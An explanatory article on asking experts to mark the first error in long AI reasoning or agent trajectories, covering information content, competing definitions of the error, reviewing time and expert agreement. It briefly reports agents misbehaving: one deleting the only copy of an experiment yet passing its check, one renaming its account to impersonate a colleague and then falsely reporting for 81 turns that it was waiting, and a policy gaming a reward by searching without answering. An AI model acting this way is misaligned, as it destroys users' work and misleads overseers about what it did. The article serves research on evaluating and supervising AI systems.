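# Asking experts to mark the first error in a long trajectory

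## Between a pass-fail verdict and a label for every step

In first-error marking, a reviewer reads a long piece of AI work from the top and names the earliest wrong step, or reports that there is none. This feedback falls between two better-known kinds, a single pass or fail for the whole piece and a separate judgement of every step. Researchers use the marks to train AI systems and to test how well other AI systems find errors.

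The demand for first-error marking comes from the length of trajectories. A *trajectory* is the full ordered record of one attempt at a task, and a *step* is a unit of that record that a reviewer can point to, such as a line of a proof or a command that a software agent ran. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 trajectories of AI agents, which are systems that work through tools over many turns. The runs averaged 28 steps for software repair, 33 for tasks in a computer terminal and 10 for bioinformatics analysis, and the longest had 200. Only someone who knows the field can say whether a given step was a mistake, and there are far more runs than these experts have time to review.

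An *outcome verdict*, a single pass or fail for the whole trajectory, takes little work to produce, and no human time where an answer key or test suite exists. But a fail doesn't show where the work went wrong, and the end of the trajectory is a poor place to look. In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, the last step was correct on its own. A pass can also mislead. One agent, short of disk space, deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment and still passed its check.

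*Full step labelling* means judging every step in the trajectory separately. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) calls it the gold standard for finding which step is to blame. The paper also calls it expensive, because an expert has to evaluate every step of every trajectory unless a formal verifier can check the logic.

### A ten-step example

Take a small problem. A class of 24 pupils visits a museum with 3 teachers. Tickets cost $5 for pupils and nothing for teachers. The bus costs $150. Everyone, teachers included, gets a $4 lunch. Three local shops give $6 each towards the trip, and the pupils split the rest equally. How much does each pupil pay? A model answers in ten steps:

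1. The group has 24 + 3 = 27 people.
2. Only pupils need tickets, so the class buys 24.
3. The tickets cost 24 × $5 = $120.
4. The bus costs $150.
5. Tickets and bus together cost $270.
6. Lunch costs 24 × $4 = $96.
7. The trip costs $270 + $96 = $366.
8. The shops give 3 × $6 = $18.
9. The pupils have $366 − $18 = $348 to pay.
10. Each pupil pays $348 ÷ 24 = $14.50.

The right answer is $15.00. Step 6 leaves out the teachers' lunches (27 × $4 is $108), and the missing $12 carries over into steps 7, 9 and 10. Step 8 doesn't involve lunch and is correct.

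| Form of feedback | What the reviewer reports here | Possible reports | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome verdict | Fail | 2 | 1 bit |
| First-error mark | Step 6 | 11 | about 3.5 bits |
| Full step labelling | 1–5 right, 6 and 7 wrong, 8 right, 9 and 10 wrong | 1,024 | 10 bits |

In the last row, a step is labelled wrong if it states something false about the trip. A labeller who checked only whether each step correctly uses the numbers it started from would mark steps 7, 9 and 10 correct. Studies differ in the rule they use.

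A reviewer who marks step 6 as the first error makes six judgements: steps 1 to 5 (the *correct prefix*) are right, and step 6 is wrong. The reviewer gives no opinion on steps 7 to 10. These four steps belong to the *faulty suffix*, which runs from the first error onward, but the term describes only their position, and step 8 is in fact correct. Of the 1,024 ways to label ten steps right or wrong, 16 are compatible with a mark at step 6. A mark at step 10 would leave exactly one, and a mark at step 1 would leave 512, so a late mark settles much more than an early one.

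Marking the first error also implies approval of the steps before it, but that approval is reliable only if the reviewer read those steps carefully. A reviewer who overlooked the lunches and marked step 9 would have unintentionally approved steps 6 and 7. The same applies to a model used as the reviewer, as in much of the research. A *locator* is any person or model that identifies the first error.

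Two other forms of feedback build on marking the first error. In a binary search, the reviewer answers a few yes-or-no questions of the form "is everything up to this step still correct?", and each answer roughly halves the range of steps that could contain the first error. In a written critique, the reviewer describes the error, for instance that step 6 forgets the three teachers and should multiply by 27.

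### How much information each form can carry

The last column of the table comes from counting the possible values of each report, since a report that picks one of *n* possibilities carries at most log₂ *n* bits. A verdict has two possible values, so it carries at most 1 bit. A first-error mark on ten steps has eleven possible values, the ten positions and "no error", so it carries at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. Ten separate right-or-wrong labels have 2¹⁰ combinations, so they carry at most 10 bits. The gap widens with length because the maximum for full labels grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the maximum for a mark grows only with its logarithm. For a 200-step agent run, the maximum is 200 bits for full labels and about 7.7 bits for a first-error mark.

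Real feedback stays below these ceilings, because a report reaches its ceiling only when all its possible values are equally likely. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) notes that a pass-fail verdict carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the verdict carries about 0.47 bits. A first-error mark on a ten-step solution also falls below its ceiling, to about 2.7 bits, when half of all solutions are error-free and the first errors in the rest are spread evenly across the steps.

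Full labels fall furthest below their ceiling because errors cluster. In the software-engineering runs that Rahman and colleagues analysed, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. For computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Suppose each label in a ten-step run depends only on the one before it, and the first step is treated as if it followed a correct one. At the software rates, the ten labels together carry about 2.3 bits, and the first-error mark alone carries 1.7. At the computer-use rates, the figures are 3.6 and 2.4 bits. This calculation is rough because real labels depend on more than the previous step, but it suggests the mark carries about two thirds to three quarters of the information in full labels, while the ceilings suggested about one third.

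### Why bits do not measure usefulness

A bit count doesn't measure how relevant the bits are to what the model has to learn. A few terms from training help explain this relevance. The *policy* is the model whose behaviour training changes. It produces the next step from the problem and the steps so far. A *reward model* is a second model that scores finished or half-finished attempts so that people need not judge each one. A *process reward model* scores the individual steps. The *advantage* is the number that sets how strongly training makes a token (a word or a fragment of one) or a step more or less likely.

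Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, computes the advantage by comparing several *rollouts*, or sampled attempts at the same problem. Suppose the policy tries the museum problem four times and succeeds once. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the average is 0.25, so in the simplest version the successful rollout has an advantage of 0.75 and each failed one has −0.25. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that when the reward depends on the output alone, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. Training therefore discourages the five correct steps of the museum solution as much as the sixth. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) addresses this problem by using a process reward model to find the first error and giving part of the correct prefix extra credit.

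*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the location of the first error helps in an idealised case. A learner has to find one hidden sequence of *L* correct steps and has |*S*| candidates for each step. The paper measures difficulty, roughly, by the longest series of attempts in which each one can still teach the learner something new about the reward. With only a verdict on the whole sequence, that length is of order |*S*|ᴸ, because the learner has to try entire sequences. When the feedback is the index of the first wrong step, the length falls to |*S*| × *L*. If step 6 is the first error, for example, the learner keeps steps 1 to 5 and varies only the sixth. The length falls to *L* when the feedback corrects the faulty step, and to a constant when it is a full demonstration.

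With five candidates for each of the ten steps, a learner needs on the order of ten million attempts to find the correct sequence from pass-fail verdicts, but on the order of fifty from first-error marks. Yet the maximum information per report differs by two and a half bits. This setting favors the mark because it assumes a single correct sequence, a locator that never errs, and a learner with no initial idea which steps are plausible. A language model that already solves the problem one time in four starts in a much better position and has less to gain from being shown its first error.

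There is also practical evidence that a model can learn a lot from few bits. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes reinforcement learning on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each. At one bit per attempt, that is at most about 320,000 bits, yet training of this kind works. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which its author labels speculative, suggests this is because the single bit concerns success at the task, while the far more numerous bits from predicting text mostly concern other things. If that is right, a first-error mark would be worth the experts' time only if the extra bits also bear on success.

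Theorists disagree about whether step-level information is needed. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step-level rewards, up to factors polynomial in the length of the trajectory. The learner fits a reward for each step so that the rewards along a trajectory add up to its known total. With enough varied trajectories, this fit assigns credit to the individual steps. The proof assumes coverage, meaning that the situations and actions the new policy will favour appear often enough in the recorded data. Emadi replies that long reasoning chains violate this assumption, since the amount of data needed for coverage can grow exponentially with length, and that the signal an early step leaves in the final outcome also fades exponentially. He gives the example of a 50-stage semiconductor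 line with 10,000 tested wafers. If the contraction rate, which governs how much of the signal survives each stage, is 0.85, final tests can inform the manufacturer about only roughly the last 47 stages. At 0.90, they can cover 72 stages, more than the line has, so it needs no checkpoint.

So the answer depends on how quickly the signal fades in the task at hand. The rate hardly matters for ten lines about a museum trip, but in a 200-step agent run, even a small difference in it may determine whether any realistic number of verdicts can teach the policy about its first steps.

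Even a correctly located first error can harm training if it is used badly. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results from using a model to locate the first error and rewarding the turns before it. This reward improved results by 3.2 points on household tasks whose steps form a chain, but success on a search task fell to zero because the policy could earn reward for searching without ever giving an answer.

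### From school mathematics to agents

The practice began with mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked human annotators to mark the first major mistake in solutions to grade-school problems, and counted every later step as incorrect. Under that rule, step 8 of the museum solution would count as incorrect too. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder problems and had human labellers stop at the first wrong step, partly because deciding whether a solution is correct without an answer key already means looking for its first mistake.

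By 2026 researchers were asking people for much the same judgement about agents. For *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators worked backwards from a failing test through a coding agent's run to the earliest decision behind the failure. Twenty-two master's and doctoral students in computer science marked the root step for *LongRCA Bench* (2026), which contains 1,140 failed runs. A model wrote factual summaries to help them navigate the runs but did not judge the cause. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of search agents, a model first proposed regions that might contain an error, and four annotators then confirmed, corrected or rejected its proposals. Rahman and colleagues had two people independently mark the first mistake in each trajectory and a third settle disagreements.

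In mathematics, "no error" and "pass" mean nearly the same thing, because a sound proof cannot contain a wrong step. But an agent can make a mistake, read the error message and fix it. The software-engineering agents that Rahman and colleagues studied still solved the task 72% of the time after a first mistake, compared with 19% for the computer-use agents. About 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point to mark. A reviewer of agents therefore has to give the verdict and the location separately, and has to decide which error to locate. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) uses the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This differs from the *first error* when the agent recovered from its first mistake and failed because of a later one.

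## What counts as the first error

Two careful reviewers can mark different steps as "the first error" in the same run and both be right, because the phrase can mean the earliest false statement, the earliest step that has to be undone, the mistake that decided the outcome, or the start of a problem that showed only later. These can be different steps in an agent's run, although in the museum solution they are all step 6, which leaves out the teachers' lunches.

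### One run, five answers

Suppose a user asks an agent to order chairs for an event at the company's Oslo office.

1. The agent opens the supplier's page and notes that delivery takes two days. The page gives three.
2. It looks up the office in the company directory and copies the address into its notes. The entry is out of date, but nothing in the directory shows that.
3. It returns to the supplier's page, notices its mistake about delivery and corrects the note.
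4. It opens the event brief to find out how many chairs to order. The brief gives the number, 40, and also the office's new address. The agent copies the number and doesn't compare the addresses.
5. It orders 40 chairs for delivery to the old address.
6. It tells the user that the order is complete.

| Target | Definition | Step |
|---|---|---|
| First false or unjustified statement | The earliest step that states something false, or something the earlier steps and observations don't support | 1 |
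| Origin of the fault | The earliest step at which the agent's information or its environment goes wrong in a way that leads to the failure | 2 |
| Decisive error | The earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success | 4 |
| First step that must be undone | The earliest step whose effect, outside the agent's own notes, any successful continuation would have to reverse | 5 |
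| Symptom | The step that delivers the failing result, or the last step if the run simply stops | 6 |

The slip in step 1 did no harm, because the agent repaired it. The fault began in step 2, but looking up the address was sensible, so nobody made a mistake there. By step 4 the agent had the right address, and if it had noticed the conflict, the order would have been correct. That oversight left nothing to undo, but the agent would have to cancel or amend the order it placed in step 5. Some effects can't be undone, and *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) mentions emails sent in error and deleted files.

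Only the first definition lets a reviewer stop reading at the marked step. A reviewer looking for a step that must be undone has to judge what the agent could still achieve from there. Finding the origin or the decisive error requires knowing how the run ended and working backwards. The choice of definition therefore affects how long an expert spends on each mark.

### Why an error in a proof never goes away

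Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, call a reasoning step erroneous if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from what came before. They attach labels to prefixes, because after an error it is unclear what "correct" means for a single step. Step 7 of the museum solution, for instance, adds correctly but adds a wrong number. Let *y*(*t*) be 1 if the first *t* steps contain an error, and 0 if they don't. Then

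*y*(*t* + 1) ≥ *y*(*t*),

because adding a step can't remove an error from the steps before it. This property is *prefix monotonicity*. For the museum solution the labels are 0 for the first five prefixes and 1 for the other five. A single mark at the switch from 0 to 1 gives the label of every prefix, and binary search relies on there being only one such switch.

In a strict proof, monotonicity captures what the reader cares about. Whoever writes a proof vouches for every line, and the argument holds only if all the lines it rests on hold. Adding correct lines can't make up for a false one. The writer has to replace the false line, which makes a different proof.

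Reasoning models write drafts, checks and revisions in one continuous text. Suppose that after step 7 the museum solver had written that teachers eat too, so lunch costs $108 and the trip $378. Subtracting the shops' $18 leaves $360, or $15.00 per pupil, which is correct. The text still contains the error at step 6, so the inequality remains true, but it no longer shows whether the solution still relies on an error. A separate label for that would be 1 after steps 6 and 7 and then return to 0. Predicting failure or judging the later steps requires this second label, which a first-error mark doesn't provide.

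Repairs also cause trouble when final answers replace step labels. Jia, Fang and colleagues train their reward model on final answers alone, so a solution with a right answer counts as error-free. This mislabels a solution that makes an error and then repairs it. Their main analysis covers only reasoning without self-correction, and they treat backtracking separately.

### Labels that can recover

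*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses two rules in place of a single switch from correct to incorrect. A step that builds on an earlier mistake counts as wrong (*error propagation*), and a step that corrects the mistake or starts a new, sound approach counts as correct (*error cessation*).

One of their examples asks which of five runners had the second-highest average speed. In step 5 of an eleven-step solution, the model divides the wrong way round and gets 0.625 for one runner instead of 1.6. In steps 6 and 7 it uses this figure to rank the runners. In step 8 it checks its work but repeats the inverted division. It finds the mistake in step 9 and finishes with the right answer. Steps 1 to 4 are labelled correct, steps 5 to 8 wrong, and steps 9 to 11 correct. Marking step 5 as the first error determines the labels for steps 1 to 5, but anyone who assumes that every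 later step is wrong will mislabel steps 9 to 11.

OpenAI's o1 model did this labelling, with the two rules in its prompt. People with university degrees checked the labels and the reasons given for them on a test set. They accepted 96.3% of o1's, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o. But the prompt was broader than the paper's rule. Read literally, it required a 0 for any step after an error if that step neither corrected the error nor introduced a new idea, even if the step didn't depend on the error. Step 8 of the museum solution only adds up the shops' gifts, so it would be correct under the paper's rule but wrong under the prompt.

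Such labels are needed because older process reward models accepted repaired solutions less often than error-free ones. Yang and colleagues tested three of these models on solutions that all reached the right answer, some without errors and others with errors that the solver had later fixed. The best model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the repaired ones. Skywork-PRM-7B accepted 93% and 59%, and MathShepherd-PRM-7B accepted 79% and 27%.

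Labelling past the first error helped less than these gaps suggest. Yang and colleagues had a model write 64 solutions to each problem and a reward model choose one. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, their reward model chose a correct solution 81.6% of the time, and the best of the others did so 77.8% of the time. But the others were trained on different and mostly shorter solutions. In a more controlled comparison, Yang and colleagues trained on the same solutions twice, once with all labels and once with everything after the first error cut off. The reward model trained with all labels scored 79.2%, and the one trained on truncated solutions scored 78.0%. When they added more truncated solutions until the number of labels was equal, the truncated version also reached 79.2%. It did slightly better than the fully labelled version when choosing from 16 or 32 solutions, and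 slightly worse when choosing from 8.

On the harder AIME 2024 problems, full labels still did better at equal label counts, 23.3% against 16.7%, but AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference is two problems. This evidence suggests that a label after the first error is worth about as much as a label from a fresh solution, so the choice between them depends mainly on which costs less.

A labeller can also miss an error that was later repaired, if they see the right answer and approve every step that led to it. To guard against this, a labelling prompt in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) instructs a model to read ahead and mark a step incorrect if later reasoning corrected a flaw in it, while ignoring small corrections that concern something else.

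### The mistake that decided the outcome

For agents, researchers often care less about the first slip than about the one that sank the run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 annotated failures by teams of AI agents, and defined the decisive error through a thought experiment. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if the trajectory τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake that agent *i* made at step *t*. Replace it with a correct action, leave the earlier steps alone and adjust the later ones. Call the new trajectory τ′. The mistake is decisive if

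*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ′) = 0.

If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest one is the target.

Which step counts as the decisive error depends on how far the later steps may change. Zhang and colleagues write that these steps are adjusted to ensure correctness. If that means the agents do everything right from then on, the earliest mistake always passes the test, as long as the task was possible. The decisive error would then always be the first mistake, which is step 1 in the chair order. On a narrower reading, only the steps that depended on the mistake change, and unrelated later mistakes stay in place. Step 1 then fails the test and step 4 passes. Zhang and colleagues probably intended this narrower reading, since they say that some mistakes do not cause the failure.

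The narrower reading also has a gap, because some failed runs have no decisive error. When two independent mistakes would each have ruined the run, correcting either one still leaves a failure. If the museum solver had also misread the bus price, fixing the lunches alone would not have produced the right answer.

In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ask for a set of steps. A step belongs to the set if it was wrong given the task and everything before it, was never corrected, and contributed to the failure, even if fixing it alone would not have rescued the run. They argue that annotators can't work out whether a fix would have rescued the run, because they have no perfect replacement action and can't regenerate the run from that point.

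The Who&When annotators did not rerun anything either. Under their guideline, they had to choose the one agent they held directly responsible for the failure, and then a step by that agent. If several agents had made mistakes, they had to choose the most serious mistake, and the guideline allowed for some subjectivity. The labels are therefore experts' judgements of responsibility, and nobody has tested them against the formula by intervention.

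### Dead ends and missing checks

An agent in an unfamiliar system has to try things, and some of them won't work. A reviewer who can only choose between "right" and "wrong" may mark the first dead end as the first error. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan and colleagues had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs of tool-using agents with one of three values:

- **+1** for a step that is correct and clearly advances the task, which includes finding and fixing an earlier error.
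- **0** for a reasonable step that achieves little, such as opening a valid web address that returns a "not found" error.
- **−1** for a step that is wrong or harmful, such as misreading a tool's output, inventing evidence or breaking a policy.

The first error is the first step labeled −1. Exploratory steps also get −1 if the agent repeats a failed action without really changing its approach. Even in successful runs, 3.8% to 14.0% of steps got −1, depending on the set of tasks, so an error in the steps so far is a poor predictor of whether the agent will fail.

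The propagation rule resembles Yang and colleagues' rule but is more explicit about when an error stops affecting later labels. After a −1, every later step that depends on the mistake also gets −1, until the agent explicitly corrects it or moves on to an independent part of the task. Step 8 in the museum example would keep its positive label under this rule.

Evidence that the rule helps is thin. Fan and colleagues had AI models label the steps, then used the labels to help choose the best of eight runs on GAIA, a set of questions that require web research and work with files. Dropping the rule cut the success rate from 64.2% to 50.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and from 58.5% to 52.8% with Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, but raised it from 49.1% to 52.8% with DeepSeek-V3.2. These figures are all multiples of 1/53, which suggests that the test had only 53 tasks and that the changes would be seven,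 three and two tasks.

Some steps are still hard to label with three labels. Step 2 of the chair order was reasonable when the agent took it, which suggests a 0, but it also brought in a false address that made the run go wrong, which suggests −1. The reviewer has to know whether to judge the step by what the agent could have known or by what happened afterwards.

Another reason omissions are hard to mark is that there may be no wrong action to point at. Fan and colleagues give the example of an agent that accepts a user's claim without calling a tool to check it. The natural place to mark that omission is the reply in which the agent accepts the claim. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case. An agent was supposed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the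 question to somebody else, and for the remaining 81 turns reported that it was waiting for a reply. The renaming is easy to mark, but the failure to check whether the question had reached Alex could be marked at almost any of those 81 turns.

### Where a fault begins and where it shows

A reviewer who checks each step only against the steps before it can mark the first error too late. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, point out that a faulty step may look plausible until its consequences appear. They apply two tests to each step. A step passes the incoming test if the problem and the earlier steps support it, and passes the outgoing test if it gives a valid basis for the next step. A checker that uses both tests never marks the first error later than one that uses only the incoming test, and sometimes marks it earlier.

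But an earlier stop is not always closer to the mistake. The outgoing test flags a sound step when the next step doesn't follow from it. Wang, Yang and colleagues therefore treat a failed outgoing test as a sign of a problem nearby, examine the passage in smaller pieces, and look separately for where the problem began.

Wang, Wen and colleagues measured how far the origin of a failure lies from its decisive error. They had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, read 95 failed runs in full and name the earliest step where something went wrong that led to the failure. They could compare its answer with the decisive step that Who&When's human annotators had marked for 88 of these runs. The two steps matched in 40 runs. Claude's step came earlier in 37, by a median of 3 steps, and later in 11. The two were within one step of each other in only 45% of the longer runs, which came from a hand-built agent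 system, compared with 66% of the shorter ones.

Where the origin came before the step that people had marked, a plan or a list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the marked step merely acted on it. If correcting the plan would have saved the run, people should have marked the plan under Who&When's own rule of taking the earliest decisive mistake. Where the origin came later, people had mostly marked a real error that the agents later repaired, and a different fault caused the failure. Under the narrower reading of the formula, a repaired error can't be decisive. So if Claude read these runs correctly, many of the disagreements are cases where the human labels don't follow Who&When's own definition. Wang, Wen and colleagues checked the 11 later cases by hand, but they have no figures on how well people would agree with Claude's annotations overall.

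In 34 of their 95 runs, a second, independent fault also contributed to the failure, so a single mark would leave something out. In eight of those, the second fault lay in the *harness*, the software that runs the agents. A separate text search of all 184 Who&When runs found 25 in which a content filter had crashed the lead agent and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Who&When attributes the failure to an agent other than the lead in 21 of them. An agent may well have gone wrong earlier in those runs, but a reviewer should also be able to report that the failure came from outside the agents' steps.

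### What an instruction sheet has to settle

**Step size.** A reviewer who marks whole steps can't point to anything smaller. In the example of the five runners, step 5 contains one correct speed and one wrong one, and marking it rejects both. The solutions to AIME problems that Yang and colleagues studied averaged about 26 steps and 12,900 tokens, or roughly 500 tokens per step. Splitting at every blank line would have broken up connected thoughts and multiplied the labelling work, so they used a model to regroup the text. Smaller steps locate the error more exactly but give the expert more places to check. One compromise is to keep long steps and have the expert highlight the wrong words.

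Whether to count an error that is later repaired depends on how the mark will be used. If training will reward the steps before the first error, the instructions should count repaired errors, so that the model doesn't learn to imitate them. If the goal is to find out why a run failed, the expert should skip them. Recording both the error and the step that repaired it serves both purposes, but the expert has to read further. It also lets researchers decide later whether training should reward the repair.

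The sheet can assign a missing check to the point where the agent had reason to make it (step 4 in the chair order) or to the first action that relied on it (step 5). It should also specify whether experts may use hindsight, because that determines whether step 2 was an error.

**Minor and fatal defects.** Uesato and colleagues asked for the first *major* mistake, and under the Who&When guideline, annotators were not to be too strict. An expert who marks any slip may stop at a harmless one in step 3 and never reach the fatal one in step 60, but if experts mark only major mistakes, the steps that training treats as correct will contain small errors. An expert can avoid both problems by noting minor defects and marking the first one that affects the result. In the chair order, the expert would write a note about the delivery time at step 1 and mark step 4 as the first error.

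## How long experts take and how well they agree

A reviewer looking for the first false or unjustified step can stop after finding it, so marking the first error should take less time than labeling every step. The time saved depends on how often the model makes errors and how long its trajectories are. The mark is useful only if it is on the right step, and careful experts often pick different steps.

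### How much reading an early stop saves

Suppose a trajectory has *T* steps and each step is wrong with probability *q*, independently of the others. The reviewer always reads step 1. They read step 2 only if step 1 is correct, which has probability 1 − *q*. They reach step *k* only if all the steps before it are correct, which has probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ⁻¹. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of steps read:

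1 + (1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)² + … + (1 − *q*)ᵀ⁻¹ = (1 − (1 − *q*)ᵀ) / *q*.

With *q* = 0.02 and *T* = 100, the reviewer reads about 43 steps on average instead of 100.

| Chance that a step is wrong | 10-step trajectory | 100-step trajectory | 200-step trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 95.2 | 181.4 |
| 2% | 9.1 | 43.4 | 49.1 |
| 10% | 6.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

An expert who stops at the first error reads at most 1/*q* steps on average, however long the trajectory, where *q* is the chance of an error at each step. Stopping early therefore saves the most reading when the trajectory is long and the model often makes mistakes. It saves almost nothing on short solutions, and little on long ones if the model rarely errs.

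Error-free trajectories limit how much reading is saved by stopping at the first error, because the reviewer has to read them to the end. At a 2% error rate per step, 13% of 100-step trajectories contain no error. The reviewer reads an average of 43 steps per trajectory, and error-free trajectories account for 13 of those. In trajectories with an error, the reviewer stops after about 35 steps on average.

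Real errors cluster, but this matters less than it seems because the reviewer stops at the first one. The formula only needs the error rate to be steady up to that point. At the 3.0% rate that Rahman and colleagues found for software-engineering agents, a reviewer of a 28-step run would read about 19 steps, about a third fewer than the full run.

The formula counts steps, but some steps take much longer to check than others. A reviewer at step 60 may have to reread step 12 to see what the agent had already established. Some checks also require information from outside the trajectory. When an agent had searched the web, Zhang and colleagues' annotators had to visit the same sites to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

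### When a verdict takes as much work as a mark

Lightman and colleagues argue that, without an easily checked final answer, marking the first error takes a human labeller about as much work as judging whether the solution is correct. The labeller has to check every step before calling a solution correct, and rejecting one means finding a mistake, which will be the first mistake if they read in order.

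This holds for a reader who goes through the solution in order, but a verdict doesn't require that, because any mistake is enough to reject a proof. An experienced referee may turn straight to the riskiest lemma, or test a claimed formula on a small case, and reject the proof within minutes. To mark the first error, the same referee would have to go back and check everything before the mistake. Marking the first error therefore takes at least as long as giving a verdict, and how much longer depends on how often experts can take such shortcuts.

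If a program can compare the final answer with a key, the verdict takes no expert time, but in the example above an expert still has to read 43 steps to mark the first error. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that most problems in MATH, the competition problems they used, have answers that can be checked this way, but they don't expect this to hold in more complex domains.

But a free verdict can also reduce how much the expert reads, because only the failed trajectories need marking. Without a verdict, an expert reads an average of 1/*q* steps for each error they locate, where *q* is the error rate per step. That is 50 steps at a 2% error rate. If the verdict let the expert skip exactly the error-free trajectories, the average for 100-step trajectories would fall to about 35. The reduction grows as the model improves. At a 0.1% error rate, the expert would read 1,000 steps per located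 error without the verdict and about 50 with it.

Checking only the final answer misses some errors, because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They had experts with doctoral-level mathematical knowledge mark the first error in solutions written by AI models, and kept 3,400 solutions as a test set. Among solutions with a right final answer, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% for MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% for the two sets with Olympiad-level problems. Experts who reviewed only solutions with wrong answers would miss these errors.

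### What the work took in practice

Zhang and colleagues' three annotators spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on the 184 runs in Who&When, or about 27 minutes of combined time per run. They first divided the runs among themselves, and each recorded the responsible agent, the decisive step and a written reason. They then discussed every label they had called uncertain, which was 15% to 30% of each person's labels. Finally, each annotator checked another's work.

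The annotators therefore spent those 27 minutes on more than choosing a step number. The figure also doesn't measure how much time stopping early would save, because the annotators were looking for decisive errors and had to follow each run to its failure.

Full labels on difficult proofs took much longer. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 52 annotators label every step of 200 AI-written solutions to recent Olympiad-level problems. Of the annotators, 35 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. They all had the official solutions and could use the internet, mathematical software and language models. A solution still took 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review on average, and the longest took up to four hours. The 1,860 steps took over 500 hours in total, or about 16 minutes each.

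In Hard2Verify, experts who stopped at the first error would have skipped at least a third of all the steps. The annotators labelled 780 steps as wrong, and the accuracy rates that Pandit and colleagues report for AI verifiers imply that 158 of the 200 solutions contained an error. Experts who stopped early would have judged one wrong step in each of these 158 solutions and skipped the other 622 wrong steps, along with any correct steps after the first error.

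The saving in hours would probably have been smaller. Under the labelling rule, any step based on an earlier error is wrong, even if its own calculation is right. Once the annotators had found an error, they could often label a later step by checking only whether it relied on that error. Most of the effort may go into checking the steps up to the first error, including deciding that it is an error.

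Who&When and Hard2Verify used different material, experts and amounts of review, so their times of 27 and 153 minutes don't show that first-error marks take a fifth as long as full labels. None of the studies discussed here timed the same experts on verdicts, first-error marks and full labels. The claim that marks take less time than full labels therefore depends on the reading-time argument, and these studies don't directly measure how many minutes marks save. A direct test would randomly assign similar trajectories to the three kinds of instruction and record how long each took.

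### How often experts choose the same step

For ProcessBench, three experts independently looked for the first error in each solution. If they didn't all agree, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth expert, and a fifth if needed, until three had given the same answer. The table shows how often the first three all agreed.

| Source of the problems | Solutions with an error | Error-free solutions |
|---|---|---|
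| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench (Olympiad level) | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad level) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Requiring all three experts to agree is a strict standard. If each expert names the right step 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three will be right in only about half of cases (0.8³ = 0.51). But the agreement figures leave out the hardest cases. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions, nearly all because no three of the five experts agreed. With those included, the first three experts agreed on somewhat under half of all solutions.

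Experts agreed more often on error-free solutions than on faulty ones, but this doesn't show that they judged the error-free ones more carefully. There is only one way to report "no error", while the mark in a faulty nine-step solution could go on any of nine steps. Two people who skimmed a solution and noticed nothing would also agree that it was correct.

Zheng and colleagues also gave the experts reference solutions, after annotators reported hesitating when they didn't know how to solve a problem, which affected their speed and the quality of their work. Annotators needed a good idea of what a correct solution would look like even to judge someone else's steps. Experts reviewing work on an unsolved problem have no reference solution, so they may well agree less.

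*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports how often two experts agreed on the verdict and on the location of the first error. To check an AI grader of solutions to university textbook problems, most of which ask for proofs, two qualified mathematicians independently judged the same 180 solutions. They agreed on whether to accept or reject a solution 89.4% of the time. When both rejected a solution, they named the same first error in 52.8% of cases, and their marks were at most one step apart in 76.9%.

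The verdict was much more reliable than the location, although the argument that both take equal effort treats the location as a by-product of reading for the verdict. If the two readers were using the same definition of the first error, at least one of them was wrong about its location in nearly half of the proofs they both rejected. Many of their marks were close together, but a reader who marks the error even one step too late still approves a faulty step.

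There are three reasons to be cautious about these figures. The 95% interval for exact agreement is wide, from 43.2% to 62.1%. Fang and colleagues deliberately included many solutions on which repeated runs of the AI grader disagreed, and these may be harder for people too. The caption of their results table also reads like a template, with instructions for how the entries "should be reported".

#### Agreement beyond chance

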